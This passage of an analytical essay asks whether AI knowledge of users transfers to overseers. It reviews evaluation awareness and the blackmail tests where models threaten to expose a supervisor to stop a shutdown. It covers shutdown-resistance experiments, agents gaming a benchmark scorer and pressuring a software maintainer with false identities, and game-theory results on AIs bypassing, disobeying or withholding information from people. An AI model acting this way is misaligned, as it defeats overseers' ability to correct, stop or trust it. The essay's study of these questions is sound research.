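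| Who can intervene | The user can, and so can anyone who reviews its code | People it never deals with, such as security staff |
| What they can see | Reviewers comment on the changes and summaries they read | Logs and monitoring that nobody mentions |
| What would prompt them | Reviewers object and users interrupt | What would alarm someone who rarely steps in |
| What happens afterwards | Users hand the task back or finish it themselves | Retraining and replacement |

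A language model may have learned some of the things in the last column from text before it helped anybody, since people have written a great deal about audits, inspections and employees who get around their managers. This supports the argument's conclusion but not premise 4, because the knowledge didn't come from users.

Software also does much of the overseeing. A filter may block a reply, or a monitor may flag unusual network traffic, before anyone has formed an opinion. A model of what people believe and want won't predict these actions, except where the assistant can guess what the people who wrote the rules were worried about.

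### What interruptions teach

The recordings of people working with a web agent that Huq, Wang and colleagues made for *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* give some idea of how far knowledge of one person's interventions extends to another's. The researchers sorted their 20 participants into four groups:

- Hands-on users stepped in often and took turns with the agent.
- Collaborative users stepped in selectively, earlier in the task, and consistently gave control back.
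- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to keep control.
- Hands-off users let the agent do nearly everything.

They then trained a separate prediction model for each of the first three groups. Each model generally did best on its own group. Takeover users were the exception, because the model trained on hands-on users predicted them better than their own model did. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of examples, since takeover users intervened at only 11 steps in the data, compared with 37 for hands-on users. They could not train a model for hands-off users because that group never intervened in the data.

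The supervisor probably resembles the takeover users, or the hands-off ones. He would intervene too rarely for an assistant to learn much from his interventions, so it might predict him better by generalizing from people who interrupt constantly. This supports premise 4. But these participants were shopping, booking travel and looking things up, and most of them intervened to correct a mistake or add a preference. Their concerns were closest to a supervisor's when they stopped the agent in advance for fear of a mistake they could not undo.

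Agents may get more practice with interruptions in future. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) treats interruptions as a normal part of working with web agents and introduces a benchmark of how well agents handle them. To do well, an agent has to understand what the user now wants. It doesn't have to foresee the interruption, though a developer could easily reward that too.

### Recognizing a test

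Users seldom help an assistant find out whether its task is real. Safety testers put models in invented situations. A model that could tell these tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, might behave well in the tests and differently elsewhere.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

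If the ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, the top score of 0.89 means that the model can correctly classify about 81% of tests and 81% of real tasks. A model that misbehaved only when it classified a task as real would then misbehave in about 19% of tests. Over ten independent tests, it would have about an 88% chance of misbehaving at least once. In practice, though, tests often resemble one another, so a model that recognizes one may well recognize the rest.

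Recognizing a test seems to depend only partly on understanding people. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's sessions from real use, all six rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Differences between the models that wrote the sessions accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, mainly because of style. The researchers corrected for this in their main scores, but the effect suggests that models judge sessions partly by their style.

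The benchmark consists of direct questions, so it measures capacity. Li and colleagues also review work on what models consider without being asked. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in some tests. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about the tests themselves from reinforcement learning on capabilities alone. A system can therefore come to think about oversight without being taught about overseers or learning about them from users. In three other studies, changing the activations linked to evaluation awareness also changed safety-relevant behavior, so models apparently act on what they recognize.

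### A manager with a secret

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of what it called agentic misalignment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known scenario. The model can read a fictional company's emails and infer from them that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

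These models used what they knew about a person to try to prevent a shutdown. But they had learned from the emails who could intervene, what he was going to do and when, and that he was hiding an affair, which they could use against him. They only had to add that a man hiding an affair would give up a good deal to keep it secret, and they could have learned that from novels.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examined which parts of a model's written reasoning lead to blackmail. The researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four openly available models. For each sentence of the reasoning, they had the model continue 100 times from just before that sentence, then compared the outcomes when its content reappeared with those when it did not. Removing statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations",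 made almost no difference. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The researchers conclude that the decision comes from recognizing leverage over the supervisor and planning how to use it, and that the talk of survival is mostly rationalization. If they are right, what the model inferred about the supervisor did more to produce the blackmail than any stated wish to survive.

The scenario is so neat that it may also prompt role-play. The affair and the deadline look like parts of a plot, and a model trained on fiction may simply continue it. In the 2025 tests, models blackmailed more often when their reasoning treated the situation as real, which is evidence against role-play. But a model continuing a story might also write as if the situation were real, so the finding isn't decisive.

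The possibility that a model is role-playing weakens premise 4 less than it weakens claims about what models tend to do. To play a blackmailer convincingly, a model has to know what the victim would fear and how he might respond, and it could use the same knowledge when it isn't role-playing. The scenario may still exaggerate what models can do, because an assistant in a real company would have to find out who could shut it down and would rarely find compromising information about that person in the same inbox.

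Similar tests on other models show how much the behavior can change. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (2026), Hryszko ran 3,000 trials with four models. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro used coercion often enough for a useful comparison. Its rate fell from 41.5% to 19.0% when Hryszko changed how the prompt framed the model's relationship with people, without changing its goals, instructions or constraints. Hryszko also describes a 2025 study by Gomez, who gave ten models an independent channel for raising concerns. Blackmail fell from 38.73% to 1.21%, even though the leverage was still available to the models.

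According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed this test without blackmailing anyone. The newer models presumably understand managers at least as well as Opus 4 did, so the improvement is probably in their disposition. How far it extends beyond the test is less certain. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the test could greatly reduce blackmail without improving behavior on a separate assessment. Newer models are also better at recognizing tests, and this one is well known.

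In a follow-up on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic looked for less dramatic failures in simulated workplaces and found agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. An agent mainly needs access to a record to alter it, but to coach someone it needs some idea of what that person will say and who will be listening. The researchers searched widely for such failures, so the cases show what can happen but not how often.

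### When a script does the shutting down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, tested whether models would resist shutdown in a scenario that involved almost no people. In the experiment, which Thorstad examines in detail, they gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, they told the model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

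Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that Grok 4 should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, it still resisted 67% of the time. Resistance fell to 2% when they ranked the instruction above all others.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were unclear. When they told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown was to replace the models with a more capable system. If the models had been resisting in order to survive, that explanation would probably not have stopped them. Thorstad adds that the study covered only one task, that nothing in it would have caused significant harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single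 model.

If unclear instructions explain most of the resistance, the models had failed to predict what the people in charge wanted, because they had a task to finish and no indication that the shutdown was more important. A better understanding of people would then have made the models easier to shut down. Grok 4's rate of 67% is hard to explain this way, since by then the instruction was fairly plain. But even Grok 4 only needed enough control over the computer to keep working and did not have to persuade or deceive anybody, so the experiment is almost no evidence about whether knowledge of users carries over to overseers.

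### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, agents in two separate cybersecurity tests acted against people and organizations outside the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs the larger incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark where each agent has to break into software through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw couldn't be used to break in. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

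Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a general way to produce answers that would pass. They hesitated to use it because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions and disqualify shortcuts. They spent days trying to defeat this check, but as far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never set it up. The agents were acting on a false belief, like Maxi when he looks for his chocolate in the wrong cupboard.

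The agents' plans took little account of people. At least 20% of the agents METR studied expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, but in the cases METR saw, their stated aim was always to trick the scorer, never a human. They did not seem interested in disguising their written reasoning, which METR's investigators later read. They paid more attention to one another. Some looked for agents that had little chance left of finishing their own tasks and pressed them to take risks for the group. However, at least one agent gave a malicious change an innocuous description, which could have misled a person. METR may have missed similar cases, since it had six days on site and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. These reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing.

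Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, although they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. The LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes an agent that decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, so this agent probably didn't stay out for lack of ability.

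The other incident involved people much more directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several false identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

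To attempt this, the agent had to work out who made the decision, what might sway that person, and how its own past activity would look to a suspicious reader. A coding assistant learns much of this by helping programmers submit changes, which requires predicting what a maintainer will accept. The attempt is so some of the best evidence that an AI can use what it learns from helping people against them. It is weaker evidence about overseers, because the maintainer had authority over the project but not over the agent. The agent's overseers were AISI's staff, whose security software flagged its unusual network traffic. They stopped every run within an hour of the alarm.

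AISI's technical report, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, says it is uncertain how far the agent recognized that it was acting against real people. If the agent took the maintainer for part of the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it believed to be real. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though it also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. AISI has no clear indication of similar behavior outside testing, so the figure of 10 runs in 122 is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

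The four cases differ greatly in how much they depended on modeling people.

| Case | What modeling people contributed | What access or supplied facts contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenario | Predicting that the supervisor would fear exposure | Emails that revealed both the shutdown and the affair |
| Palisade's shutdown tests | Almost nothing | Control over the computer |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Little, since the agents mostly modeled the scorer and one another | Hacking skill and a channel for sharing what they found |
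| Pressure on the maintainer | Choosing whom to approach and how | Open internet access and the ability to write the code |

Modeling people mattered most in the blackmail and in the pressure on the maintainer. The blackmail targeted a fictional man whose secret the researchers had supplied, and the pressure failed against a real person who had reason to be suspicious. Premise 4 is therefore well supported for general knowledge of people, such as what they fear and whom they trust, but much less so for knowledge of a particular oversight system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were wrong about the check that worried them most, and the agent that pressured the maintainer set off an alarm at AISI.

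Such gaps may not last. The Hugging Face agents got their idea of the scorer from a published paper. It misled them, but a more accurate description would have helped them. Investigators have since published detailed accounts of both incidents, including how people detected them. A future model could learn from these accounts what overseers look for, even if it has never worked for a user.

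## When an assistant that shares our goals has reason to bypass us

The agents that attacked Hugging Face and pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code were pursuing something their overseers didn't want. But game theory shows that even an AI that wants only what a person wants may sometimes serve her better by acting without asking her, ignoring her order to stop, or keeping information from her. How often it has reason to do so depends partly on how well it knows her.

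Deference means leaving a decision to the human when the AI could act without asking. Researchers study it with formal models called assistance games. In these games, a human and an AI share one payoff, but only the human knows what it rewards, so the AI has to learn this from what she does. Most of the games below are small enough to solve by hand, but *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero that gave effective help in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

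### The off-switch game

The simplest case comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). An AI has a plan that is worth *U* to a human. She knows *U*, while the AI knows only how likely each value is. The AI moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** It carries out the plan at once, for instance by disabling its off switch, and the payoff is *U*.
- **Switch itself off.** The payoff is 0.
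- **Wait.** It shows her the plan, and she either allows it or switches the AI off.

A rational human allows the plan when *U* is positive and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the AI considers possible. Without her, the AI has to act or switch itself off on the strength of its own average estimate, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). So the gain from waiting is

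E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

If a developer can correctly judge a proposed change, letting her decide is never worse on average than acting without her or switching off. Suppose a coding assistant could speed up her orders page by removing its export button. The change is worth +4 to her if she doesn't need the button and −6 if she does, and the assistant considers these equally likely. Acting yields −1 on average and switching off yields 0. Waiting for her decision yields 2 on average, because she will allow the change in the good case and stop it in the bad one.

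The gain from waiting comes entirely from the information in her choice. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. The game also needs no special rule against resisting shutdown, because the AI's only goal is to do what is better for her, and she switches it off only when that is better for her.

### How knowing someone weakens deference

Suppose the assistant becomes certain that a plan is worth exactly +1 to her. Both terms of the formula equal 1, so the gain from waiting disappears. If she also presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, waiting yields 0.9 and acting yields 1. The assistant will then bypass her for her own sake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

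An assistant doesn't have to be completely certain for this to happen. Let *p* be its probability that the developer doesn't need the export button, and let her make the wrong decision one time in ten. Then

- waiting yields 0.9 × 4*p* − 0.1 × 6(1 − *p*) = 4.2*p* − 0.6;
- acting yields 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6.

At *p* = 0.5, waiting is still better, with a value of 1.5 against −1 for acting. Acting becomes better once *p* passes about 0.93. An assistant that starts out unsure could easily reach that point by reading through her past sessions, and it would then stop asking even though its goals haven't changed.

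For an AI whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version of this trade-off:

gain from waiting = σ² × (how strongly her choice tracks *U*) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the AI)

Here "how strongly her choice tracks *U*" is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the plan rises as *U* rises. If the AI is sure of *U*, then σ = 0 and only the second term is left, which is a loss whenever she might overrule the AI.

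Developers could try to prevent this by keeping the AI unsure of what people want. But the same analysis shows that an AI less certain than its evidence warrants is also less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. The game also assumes that the AI can learn what the human wants only from whether she presses the switch. If it had another source, such as a stored profile of the user, it might have reason to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide about the plan by itself.

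*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis from one plan to a long series of orders. After each order, the AI updates its estimate of what the human values and decides whether to obey. If its model of her is correct, it does at least as well on average as an AI that always obeys, and better if she sometimes gives bad orders. As it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only orders that are the best she could have given. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from a disobedient AI, though the AI takes longer to learn what they want because their orders reveal less.

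It can be reasonable for an assistant that shares our goals to bypass us. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. To tell these cases apart, the car needs a good model of the person giving the order.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

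In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows. But a developer whose assistant has just read 100,000 lines of code doesn't know everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have information the other lacks, and finds that an AI can then have reason to bypass even a human who never makes a mistake.

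The main example is the File Deletion Game. A user wants to delete some files, and her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only she knows which. The AI has code for the job, either legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which kind it is. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

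| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the AI always waits for her decision. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she allows it. The pair averages 1 point per game.

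The best policy is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to wait when the code is modern. When it waits, she still stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. This earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. The AI sometimes runs code that she would have stopped if she had known what it was, but this loses only 1 point, and the pair now gains the 3 points for legacy code on version 1.0.

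The AI could fix this by telling her what kind of code it has. She could then allow exactly the two good combinations, and the pair would earn 2 points per game with the AI always waiting. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her and lose nothing. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing it one more can make it defer less. In one of their examples, adding one message turns an AI that always waits into one that almost never does.

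The reverse result is more troubling for assistants that model their users. If the AI knows everything the human knows, as it would with a complete user model, there is an optimal policy in which it never defers. Asking gains nothing, though it need not do harm, so even a slight inconvenience or a small risk of human error would be a reason not to ask.

Garber and colleagues show that giving people more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer to people less. In a variation of the game, the computer may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code is type A or type B.

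| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the AI to always wait, which earns 1 point per game. If she can see the full number, the best policy earns 4/3 points per game, but the AI runs type A code without asking.

A user who sees only the first digit of the version number stops all code on versions 1.0 and 1.1. If the AI ran type A code on both without asking, it would gain 1 point on version 1.0 and lose 2 on version 1.1, so it does better to wait. A user who sees the full number allows all code on version 1.1, because it is worth +0.5 points on average, so type A code loses 2 points there whether or not the AI asks. She still stops all code on version 1.0 for fear of losing 5 points. By running type A code without asking, the AI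 therefore gains 1 point on version 1.0 without losing anything on other versions.

The same reversals occur even when the user infers nothing from the fact that the AI has asked her. Garber and colleagues built these examples to show that such reversals are possible, but they leave open how often anything similar happens in practice. One would usually expect a better-informed supervisor to be worth consulting more often.

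### Three reasons to keep information from someone

An assistant can also bypass a person's judgment by controlling what she sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI that perfectly shares a person's goals would ever do this. They define observation interference as choosing an action that gives the human less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

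In one example from Emmons and colleagues, the AI has no reason to interfere. It is installing software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. If the user then runs her experiment, she gains 1 point if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she should not run it. With a log, she can run it only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The AI's best policy is therefore to turn logging on and let her see any errors. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on users' approval learned to hide errors instead. Emmons and colleagues prove that the AI never has to interfere if it knows nothing the human doesn't know and the human plays optimally. When these conditions fail, they find three reasons for it to interfere.

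An assistant that shares a user's goals may have reason to bypass her in order to signal what it knows. For example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, the software that lets programs run on Nvidia's chips. The AI knows which versions are compatible with the rest of her system, but can communicate only by removing entries from the list. The best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that whatever she picks will work.

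An AI may mislead a user to learn what she prefers. For example, a user has to choose between two computers for a job, and the AI will later have to choose one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor, but the AI doesn't know either preference. If both computers use ordinary processors, her choice reveals only the brand she likes. So the AI makes one look like a graphics machine to find out which kind she wants.

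An AI that shares a user's goals can have reason to withhold information to spare her a harder choice. Suppose she has to pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The AI can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that says only which setting is better. She is more likely to choose wrongly when the options seem close in value. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, and under the paper's error model she picks it 98% of the time. With the manual, she picks it almost every time when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. She therefore gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

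| Reason to interfere | If the two can communicate freely | If the human plays optimally |
|---|---|---|
| To signal what the AI knows | Disappears | Can remain |
| To learn her preferences | Disappears if she can tell the AI what she prefers | Disappears |
| To spare her a harder choice | No proof that it disappears | Disappears |

For the second reason, optimal play would require her to choose strangely. When both computers have ordinary processors, she would have to pick one as a code for "I prefer graphics machines", even if she liked the other better. Few people would do this without agreeing on the code beforehand. Letting the AI talk to her isn't enough either, because it lacks information from her.

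Free communication removes the first two reasons in theory, but Emmons and colleagues doubt that it always will in practice, because messages take people time and people may misunderstand them. An assistant that has read thousands of files has to leave nearly everything out of its messages. The third reason is the hardest to remove because it comes from how she chooses, not from a lack of information on either side.

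Emmons and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a person chooses among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers. She can see the first number for every product that the AI doesn't hide, and the AI can see the second number for two of the products. When she chose almost at random, the AI's best policy was to hide four of the five products, effectively choosing for her, even though she had more information than it did. As her choices became more reliable, hiding that many products did more harm than good, because it kept her from using information that only she had. So the AI's estimate of her competence largely determines how much it should let her decide.

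### Where the assumptions fail

Some of the assumptions behind these results make deference look more attractive to an AI than it would be in practice, and others make disobedience look safer than it is.

One assumption is that asking questions doesn't burden the human. According to Garber and colleagues, Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game need this assumption. Suppose that the developer never makes a mistake, but each question uses up half a point of her attention. The assistant should then stop asking about the export button once it is about 92% sure that she doesn't need it. An assistant that learns how much she dislikes questions will find more reasons not to ask them.

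*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which bypassing the supervisor goes badly. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf when its sensors show that a bracket is failing and the load will fall. The supervisor can't see this. She puts the chance of danger at 30%, and the job is worth 430 to her if it is safe and −840 if it isn't. The expected value is +49, so she would approve. Asking her carries a penalty of 100. The robot foresees her approval, concludes that asking would be a waste, and goes ahead without asking, which brings down the shelf.

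The robot in this model can't cancel the job itself, though a real one presumably could. But the failure occurs even though the robot shares her goals and correctly predicts what she would do. If she treated every question from the robot as a warning and stopped the job, the pair would average 96 points more than if the robot never asked. Tong shows that she may come to respond this way over repeated rounds. He also describes the same problem with a coding agent that finds a hidden bug in a change it has proposed.

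Another assumption is that the AI's model of the person is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where it isn't, using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an early form of assistance game. A risky plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a safe one is always worth 1. In one case out of ten, a sign error in the AI's program makes it mistake the −50 for +54.

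She can order the faulty AI to shut down, but it treats her order only as evidence about which of the two values is true. It calculates that the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54, both better than shutting down, so nothing she says can change its decision. The plan is actually worth −50 in half of these cases, or 5% of all games. This loses an average of 2.5 points per game, more than the 2 points the pair can win at best.

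If the programmers make the AI obey every shutdown order automatically, the human can earn 0.9 points per game by asking for the safe plan and shutting the AI down if it does anything else. But the faulty AI will take any route it can find on which the off switch doesn't work. Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't solve this either. A large reward makes it shut itself down when nothing is wrong, and if the reward exactly offsets what it would lose, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch will lead it to do so. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, simple module that programmers can verify, and that it should work even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

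*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Milli and colleagues for the view that it is a feature for an AI to ignore orders from a human who makes mistakes, and Carey for the view that it is a bug. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Milli and colleagues' proof that disobedience is beneficial assumes that the AI has a correct model of the person. In their simulations, an AI whose model left out some of the things the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than an AI that always obeyed. An AI whose model included everything the person cared about plus irrelevant things obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but it still did better than an AI that always obeyed.

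An assistant might believe, for example, that its supervisor cares only about speed and reliability, when he also has to keep old records for the tax authorities. If he forbids it to delete a table that slows everything down, it will find no reason for the order in its model of him and conclude that he has made a mistake. An incomplete model of a person can make an AI overconfident in the cases where it most needs correcting.

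Milli and colleagues propose that an AI test its model of a person by obeying the first several orders (ten in their simulation) and checking whether the model would have led it to do the same. If not, it goes on obeying. Carey objects that an AI can pass this test with a faulty model. If it can't distinguish two actions, one of which is shutting down, it will predict the person's orders perfectly by its own measure and still take the wrong action every time. For now, Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of obedience. That seems right, since a developer can rarely be sure that a model of a person leaves out nothing important.

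An assistant may also bypass people too readily if it underestimates how reliable they are. Companies often train language models by having people pick the better of two answers, without letting them say that the two can't be compared. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who has to choose between such options will look irrational to the AI, because she may choose differently the next time. In the export-button example, an assistant that thought the developer was wrong three times in ten, rather than one time in ten, would stop asking her at 78% certainty instead of 93%.

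Benavoli and colleagues would give a shutdown order absolute priority, so that no benefit from the task could outweigh it. This would stop Carey's faulty AI from overruling the human, provided that the programmers had made no mistake in the ranking. An accurate model of a person can also help. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt prove that an assistance-game AI will shut down when an attentive human would ask it to, under several conditions, including that the AI knows what she has observed and that she never asks for a shutdown that isn't needed.

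Finally, the payoff that the person and the AI share may not include everything she wants. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may be only the closest match to her goals, and that many formal ways of writing goals down can't express the more complex ones. She may want to make certain decisions herself, even if she makes them a little worse than the AI would. A payoff that counts only deleted files and crashed computers gives no weight to that preference.

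### Why the person may be unable to tell

An assistant bypasses a user for her benefit when it leaves her out of a decision because it expects that doing so will make her better off by her own standards. It outmaneuvers her only if it defeats her attempts to correct or stop it. An assistant that runs legacy code without asking has bypassed the user, but it hasn't outmaneuvered her if it would halt as soon as she told it to. An assistant that disables its off switch because it expects her to press it by mistake has done both, even if its reasons are good. The off-switch game doesn't capture this difference because it treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as the same move.

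The reasons for bypassing a user also differ. An assistant that does it for her benefit should stop when it learns that she objects, whereas the task-finisher described earlier would have a reason to hide its plan better. Some forms of bypassing don't depend on her being mistaken. The shortened list of CUDA versions is more useful to her if she knows how the AI shortened it, because she can then tell which versions are compatible. The disguised computer, however, works only as long as she is fooled, and she might well object to it even though the AI wants only to learn what she likes.

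The user often can't see these differences, however. Suppose she is 90% sure that her assistant shares her goals, and expects one that doesn't to run everything without asking. In the File Deletion Game, a perfectly helpful assistant runs code without asking half the time, so her confidence should fall only to about 82% after one run without asking, and to about 69% after two in a row. If helpful assistants always asked, she could conclude from a single run without asking that something was wrong. Always asking lowers the pair's score by three quarters of a point per game, and this clearer warning is part of what they get in return. If a harmful assistant copied the helpful one's pattern, she would learn nothing from the pattern.

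Emmons and colleagues prove that a person can hold accurate beliefs about the world even while an AI interferes with what she sees, as long as she knows the AI's policy. Few users know their assistant's policy. The researchers suggest that future systems could tell people when they leave out information and let people override that choice.

Reading the assistant's reasoning would also help against the task-finisher, which leaves her losses out of its calculations. It would help much less against an AI like Carey's, which is trying to serve her but has her values wrong. That AI would reason just as a good assistant would with a confused user, concluding that the plan is good for her and so her order to stop must be a mistake.

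## Whether defeating people takes less knowledge of them than helping them

Carey's faulty AI is so wrong about what the human wants that it can't help her, yet it defeats her by carrying out its plan despite her order to shut down. Premise 5 is only that nothing makes opposing people much harder than helping them. Cases like this suggest that opposing people may even be easier, because it takes less knowledge of them.

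Helping people and opposing them differ in six ways that bear on this question, and the differences don't all favor the same side. Some change how much an AI has to know, or how well it has to reason, to succeed. Others change only whether it gets a chance to use its abilities, or would gain by using them.

### What ignorance costs

In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same moment. The first player wins 1 point from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. An AI playing as the first player can toss a fair coin to choose and average 0 points against anyone, so it doesn't need to know anything about its opponent to break even. If it learns that its opponent shows heads 60% of the time, it can show heads every time and average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per round.

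Now suppose two players who can't talk each press a left or a right button. Both get 1 point if they press the same one, and nothing if they don't. This is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. An AI that knows nothing about its partner averages 0.5 points. If it knows that she presses left 90% of the time, it can average 0.9 by always pressing left.

These figures make knowledge look more valuable in cooperation, but they also assume that the partner is more predictable than the opponent. If both people made their usual choice 90% of the time, knowing that choice would raise the AI's chance of success from 50% to 90% in either game. The games differ in how much an AI loses through ignorance when the other player is good. A perfect opponent in matching pennies holds every AI to an average of 0, so an AI that knows nothing about her does as well as one that knows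 everything. With a partner who always presses left, an AI that knows this gets a point every time, while one that doesn't gets a point half the time.

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies offers each player a guarantee like the one in matching pennies. The other player's mistakes can only improve on it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares a small competitive game with a small cooperative one. In the competitive game, an AI that assumes the human will play perfectly expects 3 points, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the AI expects its human partner to help it reach the best outcome, worth 8 points, but she makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst outcome.

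*Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) points out that programs have become superb at chess and Go by playing against themselves, without needing to be given a theory of mind. A program may not need one even to predict its opponent's moves. Maia, a chess program that learned from human games, correctly predicts about half of people's moves in positions with several sensible options. It works from patterns on the board and doesn't represent what the player is thinking.

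### Cooking with people

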